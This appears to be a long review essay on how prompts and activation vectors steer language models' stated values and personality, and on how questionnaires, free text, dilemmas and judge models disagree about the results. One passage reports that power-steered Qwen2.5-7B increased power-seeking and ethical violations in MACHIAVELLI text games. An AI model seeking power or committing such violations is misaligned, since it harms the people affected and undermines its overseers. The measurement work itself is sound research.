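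In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera report more encouraging results. They gave seven models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". They then combined the answers into simulated populations and correlated PVQ scores with behaviour. The pattern of correlations resembled that in people, with an average match of .78 for a game about giving money to charity and .45 for choices among charitable causes.

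This suggests value prompts can affect choices in the expected directions. It doesn't show that the effects are as large as in people, because the match ignores their size. If three values correlate with giving at .40, .10 and −.30 in people and at .04, .01 and −.03 in a model, the match is still 1. The donation result from Kovač and colleagues is about the size of the effect, so both findings could be true of the same model.

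Yehudai and colleagues also tried replacing the value prompt, a short description of the value, with a PVQ that a value-prompted model had already filled in. The average match across the behaviour tests fell from .59 to .42. It rose slightly for GPT-OSS-120B but fell from .56 to .17 for Qwen3-235B. For some models, then, the completed PVQ steered behaviour much less effectively than the short description did.

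### What the test shares with the prompt

The personality studies are compatible because their tests overlap with the prompt to different degrees. One BFI item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and "talkative" is also one of the adjectives that Serapio-García and colleagues used in their prompts. A model that receives both only has to match the words. For the posts, the model has to write something new, but it can still reuse the prompt's vocabulary. When the researchers prompted Flan-PaLM 540B for extreme neuroticism, its posts often included words such as "nervous", "stressed" and "depressed", which a tool that infers personality from text is likely to pick up.

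In the card game, the model can only answer with a number. To act on the persona, it has to infer that a disciplined person would turn over fewer cards and then prioritise that over the instruction to maximise points. Two inventories can therefore agree closely about a steered model while both fail to predict its behaviour in a task like this.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026) supports this explanation. It compared steering methods based on different kinds of material. Methods based on a model's own choices changed its behaviour 13.5 times as much as its self-reports, measured in log-odds. Methods based on risk dispositions or Big Five profiles changed behaviour only 0.06 times as much as self-reports. If models were simply hard to steer in behavioural tasks, the methods based on choices should have failed too.

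The same study found that prompts describing a disposition also had little effect on behaviour, so weak steering can't explain the gap. The gap doesn't depend on one shared phrase either. When the researchers removed an opening phrase shared by the steering material and the BFI items, the two instruments they compared moved together rather than apart. The overlap in content may be what matters, because both the steering material and the questionnaire describe what someone is like.

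Persona prompts can have large effects on choices when the options clearly express the target value, as in the role-play experiment by Huang and colleagues. They may also affect tasks with no obvious connection to the trait. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses the adjectives from Serapio-García and colleagues and reports changes in capabilities and safety. These results suggest that personas can change more than what a model says about itself. But a change in a benchmark score doesn't show that the model is acting out the intended trait, since the persona could just be distracting it.

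### Whether one task can test a broad trait

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with *The Personality Illusion*, questions whether the earlier paper's tests were fair. It points out that broad personality traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behaviour, even in people. An agreeable person might give way in an argument about dinner but stand firm on a moral question.

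Averaging several tasks would help detect a trait that a single task could easily miss. Suppose ten tasks each correlate at .20 with agreeableness and at .10 with one another. Their average would correlate with agreeableness at about .46, because influences specific to one task partly cancel out.

This objection has limited force, because steering can change self-ratings by much more than people normally differ. If a persona raised self-rated agreeableness by three standard deviations and the human correlation of .20 applied, sycophancy should rise by about 0.6 standard deviations, which should be visible over many runs. The human correlation may not apply to a prompted change, but then the questionnaire score is a poor guide to behaviour anyway.

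Kocielnik and colleagues tested the objection on 11 models by asking about the task itself instead of broad traits, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. In people, stated intentions like these correlate with behaviour at about .47. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers correlated with their behaviour at an average of .40 across the card game, the sycophancy test and a test of honesty about confidence. The Big Five traits correlated with behaviour on the same tasks at no more than .07.

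More specific questions therefore help, but part of the improvement came from asking them in the same conversation as the task. The table shows the results when the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 |

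A model's sycophancy scores in the two set-ups correlated at only −.02 on average, while its answers to the questions correlated at .59. The questions had apparently influenced how the model behaved afterwards, so they no longer seemed accurate once they were removed from the conversation. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between answers and behaviour across separate conversations when the tasks were combined.

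Giving the models 30 varied character descriptions made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but not better predictors of their behaviour. None of the nine models that lacked a clear link between self-reports and behaviour gained one, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38. This doesn't test steering directly, because the characters weren't designed to raise or lower a particular trait.

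A developer who steers a model toward benevolence should give it the questionnaire and the dilemmas in separate conversations. In a shared conversation, the model's ratings may influence its choices, so its answers to the two could agree even if it would choose differently without being asked about its values first.

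## Steering toward benevolence by prompt and by activation vector

Many models score high on benevolence before steering, which makes it a harder target than most personality traits. Researchers have steered models toward benevolence with prompts and with activation vectors, but how well it appears to have worked varies quite a lot between the instruments they used.

### Value personas on the PVQ-RR

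Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini a persona for each of the ten Schwartz values. The benevolent persona described an individual who values benevolence, "characterised by benefaction, benignity, love". They chose these descriptors by ranking Schwartz's own terms and their synonyms on their similarity to the value's name. They also wrote a reverse persona for each value, describing someone who does not value it, and a neutral persona, which read "You are a neutral individual".

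The model took the PVQ-RR 300 times as each persona, with all 57 items in a single prompt. The table shows t values for benevolence and power, and each row compares the personas on one value. A t value is the difference from the neutral persona divided by the standard error of that difference.

| PVQ-RR scale | Persona that values it | Persona that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 54.69 | −86.00 |
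| Benevolence: dependability | 35.13 | −102.87 |
| Power: dominance | 113.96 | −41.20 |
| Power: resources | 122.98 | −33.35 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but a t value grows with the number of runs. With 300 runs per persona, multiplying t by √(2/300) gives the difference in standard deviations. The benevolent persona raised caring by about 4.5 standard deviations and dependability by about 2.9. These standard deviations measure the variation between runs of one model, which is small, so the effects may be only a point or two on the rating scale.

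Benevolence fell further than it rose, while power rose further than it fell. One would expect this if benevolence started near the top of the scale and power near the bottom.

The neutral persona probably also made the benevolent one look more effective. In an earlier test, Hyland and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to describe the personality that its creators wanted it to have. Its answers averaged 4.61 for caring and 4.88 for dependability. The reported averages run from 0 to 5, apparently because the researchers subtracted one from each rating, so these scores left room for gains of only 0.39 and 0.12.

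If the benevolent persona had scored a perfect 5 in all 300 runs, its t values against those earlier scores would have been about 13 and 6.5. The reported values are 54.69 and 35.13, so the neutral persona probably rated benevolence well below the model's default. A developer who wants to know what steering adds to the ordinary model should use that model as the baseline.

The wording of the test also made it easy to pass. The prompt asked the model to rate how well each statement reflected "the personality style that has been given to you", so the model only had to match the statements to the persona. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only questionnaire answers, and describe the personas as simulations rather than evidence of stable motives.

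Items measuring the same value also agreed more when they shared a prompt. In the unsteered model, Cronbach's alpha for the caring items was .75 when the whole questionnaire was in one prompt, but only .08 when each item had its own prompt. For the dependability items, alpha was .34 and about zero. The model may keep its ratings consistent with others in the same prompt, although scores close to the maximum also vary too little to give a high alpha. Either way, agreement between items in a single prompt is weak evidence that they measure a stable priority.

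### A prompt that barely moved Value Portrait

When Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o toward benevolence, its benevolence score on Value Portrait rose by only 0.11, about 2% of the six-point scale's range. Its security score rose by 1.08, or about 22%. Prompts for universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction each raised their target value more than any other value.

Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. That seems unlikely to be the main reason for their results, because models of that period could usually recognise the benevolent option in the study's dilemmas.

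One alternative explanation is that benevolence already scored high before steering, as it was among the highest-scoring values for most of the 44 models that Han and colleagues tested. Centring the scores could also hide an increase. If the prompt raised the benevolence items by 0.60 and the average item by 0.49, the centred benevolence score would rise by only 0.11.

Some of the benevolence labels are also probably wrong, and there is no reason to expect a prompt that made GPT-4o more benevolent to raise its ratings of mislabelled responses.

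The two prompt experiments used different models, prompts and baselines, so we can't attribute the gap between their results to the instruments alone. A developer could settle whether the instruments produce different results by giving both to one model under the same prompt.

### Computing a value vector

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, came closer to that design. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with activation vectors and tested it on the PVQ in two formats, on Value Portrait, on a set of dilemmas, and on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that score a player's power-seeking and ethical violations. They ran parts of the experiment on six other models. All seven are small or medium-sized open models that newer ones now outperform.

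To find the vectors, the researchers took 26,334 opening messages from real conversations between people and chatbots and had the model answer them. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed benevolence. The model represents each token at each layer as a list of 3,584 numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over all the tokens in the benevolent answers, did the same for the other answers, and subtracted:

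v = (mean activation, value expressed) − (mean activation, value not expressed)

They did this twice, once with no system prompt, which gave the intrinsic vector, and once with a system prompt telling the model to value benevolence, which gave the prompted vector. They drew the system prompts at random from a set of 500, made from five templates with 100 definitions of the value each.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the activations averaged (0.8, 0.1) in the benevolent answers and (0.5, 0.3) in the others, the vector would be the difference, (0.3, −0.2). At a strength of 4, the researchers would add (1.2, −0.8) at every token, and an activation of (0.6, 0.2) would become (1.8, −0.6). In the real experiment, they added both benevolence vectors at layer 14.

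The subtraction can also pick up differences unrelated to the value. Questions about friends and family probably get benevolent answers more often than questions about software, so the vector may partly encode the topic. The paper's example for achievement has this problem, since the answer that expresses the value is about getting a higher salary and the one that doesn't is about separating self-worth from productivity.

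Human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-4o-mini's judgements. Agreement averaged 95.0% for benevolence and 91.5% across all the values. This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini could tell which answers were benevolent, but it doesn't rule out differences in topic between the two groups.

### Ratings and free text from the same questionnaire

Besides the usual six-point ratings, Han, Lim and colleagues used a free-form version of the PVQ-40, in which the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10.

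The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's gains in English, averaged over all ten values. The ordinary scale covers five points and the free-form scale covers ten, so the table also gives each gain as a share of its scale's range.

| Vector | Six-point ratings | Share of range | Free-form score | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | 37% | +1.03 | 10% |
| Prompted | +2.44 | 49% | +1.12 | 11% |

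The intrinsic and prompted vectors both worked in both formats, and the prompted one had the larger effect. Both vectors moved the ratings more than the free text. As a share of the range, the shift in ratings was about 3.6 times as large for the intrinsic vector and about 4.4 times as large for the prompted one. The prompted vector's advantage is clear in the ratings but is only about 1% of the range in free text.

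Part of this difference may come from how GPT-4o uses its scale, since scores have less room to change if the judge rarely gives any near 0 or 10. Similar wording in the questionnaire and a persona prompt can't explain the difference, because the model took the test without a steering prompt.

A vector can still favour the words used in the questionnaire. Han, Lim and colleagues listed the words each vector makes more likely, and the list for the prompted benevolence vector begins with "kindness", "compassion" and "caring". A model with those concepts already active might rate a portrait of a helpful person as more like itself, even if its advice changed much less.

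Some of the templates behind the prompted vector also resemble questionnaires. One gives the model a value score of 6 on a scale from 1 to 6. Another includes a multiple-choice question about whether it prioritises the value, already answered "Strongly agree". If the answers in both groups came from the same prompts, much of the templates' influence would cancel out in the subtraction, but any that remained would help on the PVQ in particular.

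### When stronger steering lowers one score and raises the other

The two formats disagree more for the smaller Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B. These results are again averages over ten values, all using the prompted vector.

| Model | Strength | Language | Six-point ratings | Free-form score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | English | +1.73 | +0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | English | +1.02 | +0.88 |
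| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | Chinese | −1.71 | +0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | Korean | −1.10 | +0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | English | −0.30 | +0.56 |

In English, doubling the steering strength for Llama from 2 to 4 cut the gain in ratings by about 40% but almost doubled the gain in free text, so a developer would choose 2 based on the ratings and 4 based on the free text. In the last three rows, the formats give conflicting results on whether steering raised the target value at all.

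Strong steering may disrupt the model's ability to choose a rating while it can still write about the value. If the model falls back on "not like me at all", it would get a low score even if its text was benevolent. The free-form scores could also be misleading, since GPT-4o may give a high score to a disjointed answer that mentions the value often. Reading a sample of the answers would help a developer decide which score to trust.

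At a strength of 4, the ranking of the two English Llama vectors also depends on the format. The intrinsic vector did better than the other in the ratings (+1.54 against +1.02) but worse in free text (+0.63 against +0.88).

### Removing what the two vectors share

The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value point in similar directions, so Han, Lim and colleagues tested what remained of each after they removed the part it shared with the other. For a prompted vector p and an intrinsic vector i, the part of p at right angles to i is:

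p − (p·i / i·i) i

where p·i is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If i is (1, 0) and p is (1, 1), this leaves (0, 1). Swapping the vectors in the formula leaves (0.5, −0.5) of i.

The gains for Qwen2.5-7B in English were:

| Remaining part | Six-point ratings | Share of range | Free-form score | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the intrinsic vector | +0.23 | 5% | +0.57 | 6% |
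| Of the prompted vector | +1.31 | 26% | +0.52 | 5% |

Measured by the ratings, the remainder of the prompted vector was more than five times as effective as the remainder of the intrinsic vector, but in free text the intrinsic remainder was slightly more effective.

The lead in free text is too small to be strong evidence. It was larger in Chinese (+0.63 against +0.20), but the order was the opposite in Spanish, French and Korean, and the averages over all five languages were +0.48 and +0.52. Llama showed no such reversal in English. The reliable finding for Qwen2.5-7B is that a large difference in the ratings nearly disappears in free text. A developer who saw only the ratings might discard the remainder of the intrinsic vector as useless, although it was about as effective as the other one at changing what the model wrote.

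The formula may partly explain the weak result in the ratings. When two vectors point in similar directions, their remainders point partly in opposite directions. In the example, the remainders (0, 1) and (0.5, −0.5) have second entries with opposite signs. Adding the intrinsic vector's remainder therefore also subtracts some of the prompted vector's remainder, which had a large effect on the ratings.

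The word lists for benevolence fit this explanation. The remainder of the prompted vector makes "caring", "generosity" and word fragments such as "bene" more likely, and "topics" and "discuss" less likely. The remainder of the intrinsic vector does roughly the reverse. So the small effect of this second remainder on the ratings doesn't show that the intrinsic vector contributes almost nothing of its own.

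The lists also support the worry about topics. The top words for the remainder of the intrinsic benevolence vector include "topics", "discussing", "conversations" and "activities", which have more to do with the subject of a conversation than with helping anyone.

### Tuning on the instrument that scores the result

The six-point PVQ had an advantage over the other instruments because Han, Lim and colleagues used it to tune the steering. For each value, they tried the vector at different layers and at strengths from 1 to 10, then kept the layer with the highest average PVQ score. They set the strength as high as they could without lowering the model's score by five points or more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

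Choosing the best of many layers favours those that did well by chance. Averaging over ten strengths reduces this problem, but the chosen layer may also work better for the PVQ than for other tests. Suppose steering at one layer raises PVQ ratings by 1.9 points and free-form scores by 0.5, while steering at another raises them by 1.5 and 1.0. Tuning on the PVQ picks the first layer, which makes the ratings look much easier to steer than free text. The difference would be smaller at the second layer, which tuning on free text would pick.

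The other results are therefore a fairer test of the vectors, to varying degrees. The free-form PVQ uses the same portraits as the tuning test. Value Portrait uses the same six-point scale, and its designers chose items for their correlations with the PVQ. The dilemmas and MACHIAVELLI differ more from the tuning test in both content and format.

The researchers also used the PVQ to check their method. At a strength of 5, vectors from whole answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score more than vectors from the first, middle or last five tokens. Subtracting the averages of the two groups of answers also worked better than using logistic regression to find a direction that separates them (a gain of 2.84 against 1.87 for the prompted vector). These comparisons could have come out differently on the dilemmas.

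The researchers tested whether the steering effects held in four more models, again using only the six-point PVQ. In English, the prompted vector did better than the intrinsic one in all four, with gains of 1.17 to 2.11 points against 0.85 to 1.24. This shows that the advantage carries over to other models, but not whether it would hold on other instruments.

A developer could avoid the problem by tuning on one instrument and reporting the results on another, then swapping them. If the best layer differed between the PVQ and the dilemmas, that would be evidence that the instruments disagree.

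### The starting point for benevolence

The results so far are averages over ten values, and benevolence may differ from the average. Han, Lim and colleagues plot the benevolence scores on the six-point PVQ, the dilemmas and Value Portrait, but don't give the numbers. They give benevolence as an example of a value that is hard to raise because the unsteered model already expresses it.

To test this explanation, they compared unsteered PVQ scores with steering effects across values and models. The correlation was −.66 for the intrinsic vectors and −.74 for the prompted ones, so values that started higher tended to gain less.

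These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the steering effect is the steered score minus the unsteered score. A model that happens to score high before steering will therefore tend to show a smaller gain. Even if steered and unsteered scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between the unsteered score and the steering effect would be about −.71.

At a strength of 5, the prompted vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's average PVQ score from 2.92 to 5.76 out of 6, which is 92% of the possible increase. When nearly every value ends up close to the maximum, the size of each gain depends mostly on the starting score, so the PVQ is a poor test of whether the model is easier to steer toward power than toward benevolence.

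The dilemmas have a similar problem, because the unsteered answers may already be very considerate. GPT-4o wrote 3,000 situations, and the researchers discarded 27 faulty ones. For each remaining situation, GPT-4o-mini compared the steered and unsteered answers and chose the one that expressed the target value more strongly, or called it a tie. This scoring has no fixed maximum, but the steered answer has to be noticeably more benevolent than the unsteered one to be chosen.

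In one dilemma, a team leader called Emily has to decide whether to ask Jake, who is having problems at home, to work extra hours before a deadline. The unsteered model's advice was to talk to Jake privately, offer flexible hours, share out the work and extend the deadline if possible. With the intrinsic benevolence vector, its advice was to not ask for the extra hours, to offer flexible arrangements, counselling or time off, and to reconsider the timeline.

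The steered answer is firmer but gives mostly the same practical advice. A judge could reasonably call this a tie, and a developer might then conclude that steering had failed, when the model was already benevolent without it. Dilemmas in which the unsteered model usually puts another value first would be a better test.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. The researchers' prompt puts the unsteered answer first and the steered one second, so a bias toward whichever answer comes second would look like a steering effect. When they repeated the comparison with other judges, the general trends were the same, but the judges agreed only moderately (kappa = .44 for the intrinsic vectors and .43 for the prompted ones).

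Hyland and colleagues used a reverse persona to lower benevolence, which avoided the PVQ-RR's lack of room for higher scores. Scoring the dilemmas and free text under similar steering would show whether the instruments agree when benevolence falls.

### Power-seeking in text adventures

MACHIAVELLI gives the clearest separate numbers for benevolence. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B toward benevolence or power and measured how much its scores differed from the unsteered model's.

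| Vector | Power-seeking | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted benevolence | −3.1% | −7.5% |
| Intrinsic benevolence | −3.2% | −9.8% |
| Prompted power | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Intrinsic power | +6.6% | +9.0% |

Both benevolence vectors reduced power-seeking and violations, and both power vectors increased them. Worse play alone would not explain these opposite effects, though steering can make a model worse at a game, and a model that achieves less might break fewer rules as a result. The result also doesn't depend on how any language model tends to use a rating scale to describe itself.

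The benevolence effects are modest, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for them. The prompted vectors did better in the average PVQ ratings, but for benevolence, the intrinsic vector reduced violations slightly more and power-seeking by about the same amount. For power, the prompted vector had the larger effect on both scores. The best vector may depend on the value as well as the instrument.

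MACHIAVELLI also measures something narrower than benevolence. A player can avoid seeking power and committing ethical violations without ever helping a friend. A more benevolent model would be expected to score lower on these measures, but a more cautious or conformist one could too.

Han, Lim and colleagues also compared their vectors with persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness from earlier research. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles. The intrinsic benevolence vector had similarities of .31 with altruism and .37 with forgiveness, and the prompted one had .42 and .39. The intrinsic power vector had similarities of .03 and −.21.

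This is some evidence that the benevolence vectors encode concern for others and not just a general effect of steering. But the prompted power vector also had a similarity of .23 with altruism, even though power lies opposite benevolence on Schwartz's circle. The researchers point out that persona vectors come from persona-style prompts too, so part of the similarity probably reflects the method.

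### Results for benevolence by instrument

The instruments in the table differ in how much room they leave for scores to improve and how closely they resemble the steering material. MACHIAVELLI is the only instrument with reported vector results for benevolence alone, so some rows give the average over ten values or the researchers' explanation instead.

| Instrument | Steering method and model | Conclusion about benevolence |
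|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR | Persona prompt, GPT-4o-mini | Large increase over a neutral persona: about 4.5 standard deviations for caring and 2.9 for dependability |
| Value Portrait | Prompt, GPT-4o | Almost no increase (+0.11) |
| Six-point PVQ | Vectors, Qwen2.5-7B | Little room to rise; average gains over ten values of 37% and 49% of the range |
| Free-form PVQ | Vectors, Qwen2.5-7B | Average gains over ten values of only 10% and 11% of the range |
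| Dilemmas | Vectors, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard to detect an increase because the unsteered advice is already benevolent |
| Value Portrait | Vectors, Qwen2.5-7B | Increase in the average over ten values |
| MACHIAVELLI | Vectors, Qwen2.5-7B | Modest change in the expected direction: power-seeking down about 3%, violations down 7.5% to 9.8% |

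## What steering one value does to the others

If steering makes a model more benevolent, Schwartz's theory predicts that the neighbouring value, universalism, will also rise and that the opposing values, power and achievement, will fall. Researchers call these changes in other values spillover. If power and tradition rise as much as benevolence does, the steering has probably changed something more general, such as how opinionated the model's answers are, which can't be detected from the benevolence score alone.

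### Separating the target from the rest

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct toward one of four concerns in climate debates, such as factual accuracy or social justice. For each of 200 questions, a judge model compared the steered answer with the unsteered one on all four concerns. The net steering effect is how often the steered answer won on the target concern minus how often it won on the other three.

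With ordinary steering vectors, the steered answer won 55.2% of the time on the target value and 49.4% on the others, a net effect of about 6 points. Pan and colleagues attribute this low figure to overlap between the vectors. In a larger Llama model, the vectors had cosine similarities of .70 to .85, so adding one also moved the activations far along the other three. When the researchers combined all four vectors to cancel the movement along the non-target ones, the net effect rose to 14 points.

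Most of that gain came from a fall in the win rate on the other values, from 49.4% to 42.9%. The win rate on the target rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. A net score does not show how much each change contributed. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of steering in long conversations, notes the same limitation in its own measure, the difference between two value scores.

The net steering effect also counts all spillover as a fault, even though a benevolence vector that raises universalism is working correctly under Schwartz's theory. To test the theory, a developer needs a separate score and prediction for each value.

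Scores based on free text are at particular risk of moving together. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models toward about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness, and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. A single pattern, from terse to elaborate answers, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects. These behaviours aren't Schwartz values, but a more elaborate answer would have more room to mention friendship, fairness and safety.

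### Comparing steering vectors with the circle

*Steering Geometry*, from September 2026, makes a prediction for every pair of values. It places twenty values around the circle: the nineteen in Schwartz's refined theory, plus objectivity as a form of universalism. Neighbours are 360°/20 = 18° apart, and the predicted similarity of two values is:

cos(k × 18°)

where k is the number of steps between them by the shorter route. The caring form of benevolence is one step from concern for all people (.95), five steps from tradition (0) and ten steps from power over others (−1).

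The researchers built 26,428 items, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer meant to be neutral. Most came from arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. For each value, they sampled 200 items, used 180 to make a steering vector and kept 20 for testing. They subtracted the average of all twenty vectors from each one and calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs. They then computed the rank correlation between these similarities and the predictions.

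They compared seven steering methods. Four use differences between the model's activations for the two kinds of answer. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the average difference, and sparse activation steering (SAS) does much the same after breaking the activations down into more interpretable features. The other three derive a vector from an objective for the model's output. OPT, for example, adjusts the vector to make the value-expressing answer more probable and the other answer less probable. Any vector that does this satisfies the objective, even if it has little to do with how the model represents benevolence.

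The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The accuracy gain is the percentage-point increase in how often the base model chose the answer that expressed the target value.

| Method | Derived from | Fit with circle, base model | Fit with circle, instruction-tuned | Accuracy gain, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations | .51 | .33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | Activations | .46 | .24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | .40 | .20 | 9.4 |
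| ODESteer | Activations | .27 | .21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | Output | .12 | −.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | Output | .11 | .06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | Output | .03 | −.06 | 5.5 |

SAS and OPT differ greatly in how well they fit the circle, but their accuracy on the target value differs by only about half a percentage point, or two answers out of 400 (20 test questions for each of 20 values). OPT was also slightly more accurate than SphericalSteer, even though SphericalSteer's vectors fit the circle far better. A developer who scored only the target value couldn't tell which methods fit the circle well.

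Target scores differed more on Llama-3.1-8B, where SAS gained 19.9 points and OPT only 6.0, but a larger gain still didn't reliably mean a better fit. COLD-Steer gained 7.5 points with a fit of −.04, while ODESteer gained 6.6 with a fit of .31.

Instruction tuning weakened the fit to the circle for all seven methods and roughly halved it for CAA. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the base-model results probably overstate how well the circle would fit in practice.

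Overlapping labels may also explain some of the fit. About 9,300 arguments supplied more than 25,000 of the items, so a typical argument appears under two or three values. If crowdworkers often labelled the same argument as both benevolence and universalism, the vectors for those values would be similar partly because they came from similar text. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the fit fell from .51 to .31 for SAS and from .11 to .07 for OPT. SAS still fit better than OPT, although only about half the items in this check had a single label.

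The value vectors of Han, Lim and colleagues also partly fit the circle. The component shared by the intrinsic and prompted vectors reproduced it, but the difference between the two vectors did not.

### From similar vectors to different answers

Similar vectors don't necessarily have similar effects on a model's answers. *Steering Geometry* tested this by steering toward each value in turn and measuring the change in accuracy on all the others. This gave a 20 × 20 transfer matrix with 380 entries for pairs of different values.

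Some vectors have strong effects on everything, and some values are easy to raise whatever the target. The researchers removed both influences by taking out the average of each row and column. These invented results, in percentage points, show what that does:

| Steered toward | Change in universalism | Change in achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +9 | +5 |
| Power | +5 | +9 |

Every row and column averages +7. After these averages are removed, steering toward benevolence has an effect of +2 on universalism and −2 on achievement. This pattern matches the theory, but achievement rose by 5 points before the adjustment.

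*Steering Geometry* concludes that methods with a better fit suppress opposing values. But its transfer scores all use the centred matrix, so they show only that opposing values fell relative to neighbouring ones. A developer would have to look at the raw changes to find out whether power fell or every value rose.

The activation-based and output-based methods do differ in their relative pattern. The researchers averaged the centred effects at each distance around the circle, from one step to ten, and checked how consistently the averages declined with distance. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady decline, the activation-based methods scored .33 to .83 on Qwen and the output-based ones .08 to .20. On Llama, the activation-based methods scored .43 to .99, while the output-based ones scored below zero because they tended to help opposing values more than neighbouring ones.

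Each entry in the matrix comes from only 20 questions, so a single answer can change it by 5 points. Averaging up to 40 entries at each distance removes much of this noise, but the effect of one particular value on another remains very uncertain.

Checking the vectors cannot replace measuring these effects. Across the seven methods and two models, one measure of transfer correlated at .84 with fit to the circle and at .78 with accuracy on the target. With only 14 cases, that difference is too small to show which predicts transfer better. In the study by Ong and colleagues, the similarity of two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

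Spillover between two values can depend on which one is steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports a related imbalance, in which conformity dominated hedonism when a model was steered toward both of these opposed Schwartz values at once. Cosine similarity and the theoretical matrix can't predict differences between the two directions because each gives a pair of values a single number.

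*Steering Geometry* also measures behaviour in only one format, a choice between two written answers, and the methods made their vectors from the same kind of item. The study shows that vectors with similar target scores can affect other values differently on one instrument, but not whether the PVQ or free text would show the same differences. Testing that would require repeating the transfer matrix with another instrument and comparing the entries.

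### Which prompts reproduce the circle on the PVQ-RR

Separate evidence comes from ratings collected with prompts instead of vectors. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested the six models that reproduced the human circle only under one prompting strategy. It compared five kinds of prompt, running each 300 times at each of two temperatures, with all 57 items together. It then mapped the correlations between values for each prompt and compared each map with the human one.

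The table shows the range of misfit across models and temperatures. Misfit is the sum of squared distances between the two maps, so lower values mean a closer match.

| What the prompt added to the instructions | Misfit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | .42 to .92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | .15 to .75 |
| A short persona written by the model | .22 to .58 |
| A title and surname | .12 to .71 |
| A value to hold | .10 to .23 |

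Naming a value was the only approach that came close to the human map for every model, though demographic details did slightly better for Gemma 2 27B at the higher temperature (.15 against .17).

Without a persona, the models' answers barely varied between runs, so the poor fit doesn't prove that the models connect values differently from people. The value prompts created variation by giving a model different priorities in different runs.

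Rozen and colleagues took the wording of these prompts from a best-worst survey, so a model might have to answer as a person who is "obeying all rules and laws". The prompted value scored highest on average. In five of the six models, scores for the other values rose and fell in a smooth wave around the circle, with neighbouring values high and distant ones low, as the theory predicts. The averages cover all nineteen prompts, which cancels out each value's usual score. They don't show whether the distant values fell below their unprompted level or just rose less than the others.

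*Teaching Values to Machines* found a similar circle in seven models with the 40-item PVQ. It also asked the models to agree or disagree with statements about politics, ethics and personality. In Qwen3-235B, prompts for conservation and openness to change produced negatively correlated patterns of agreement, as did prompts for self-enhancement and self-transcendence. So the opposition between values appears outside the PVQ too, although in both tests the model is describing the character in the prompt.

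### When the judge confuses neighbouring values

When a judge model scores free text, it can mistake one value for another, which can look like spillover. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, measured such mistakes on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten basic values. They asked models to name, in order, the three values each text expressed most clearly.

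Across the 20 models in the main analysis, the first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the top three included the correct value 89.2% of the time. Neighbours on the circle accounted for 50.9% of the errors. They would have accounted for 24.4% if the models had made the same number of errors for each value and used each wrong label equally often, but mixed them up at random.

Ambiguous texts don't seem to be the main cause of the models' errors. Two people independently labelled each text and chose the same value only 62.4% of the time, but even on the 611 texts where both agreed with the reference label, the models' accuracy was only 70.6%.

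Many of the confusions between values went mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of universalism (concern for everyone) texts as benevolence (care for particular people), but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism.

Suppose a developer steers a model toward universalism, and 30 in every 100 answers change from expressing no value to expressing universalism, while the number expressing benevolence stays the same. A judge with the average error rates would label 47.5% of the new answers as universalism and 29.5% as benevolence. The universalism score would rise by about 14 points and the benevolence score by about 9, which would look like strong spillover between neighbouring values. If the developer steered toward benevolence instead and got 30 more benevolent answers, the benevolence score would rise by about 25 points and the universalism score by only 1.

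This kind of error is hard to notice because it produces the pattern that Schwartz's theory predicts. A fall in an opposing value is better evidence, since the models confused opposites less often than chance (6.4% of errors, against 10.8% expected by chance). However, the judge has to score each value separately, or a rise in benevolence will automatically lower the scores of other values, as in a forced ranking.

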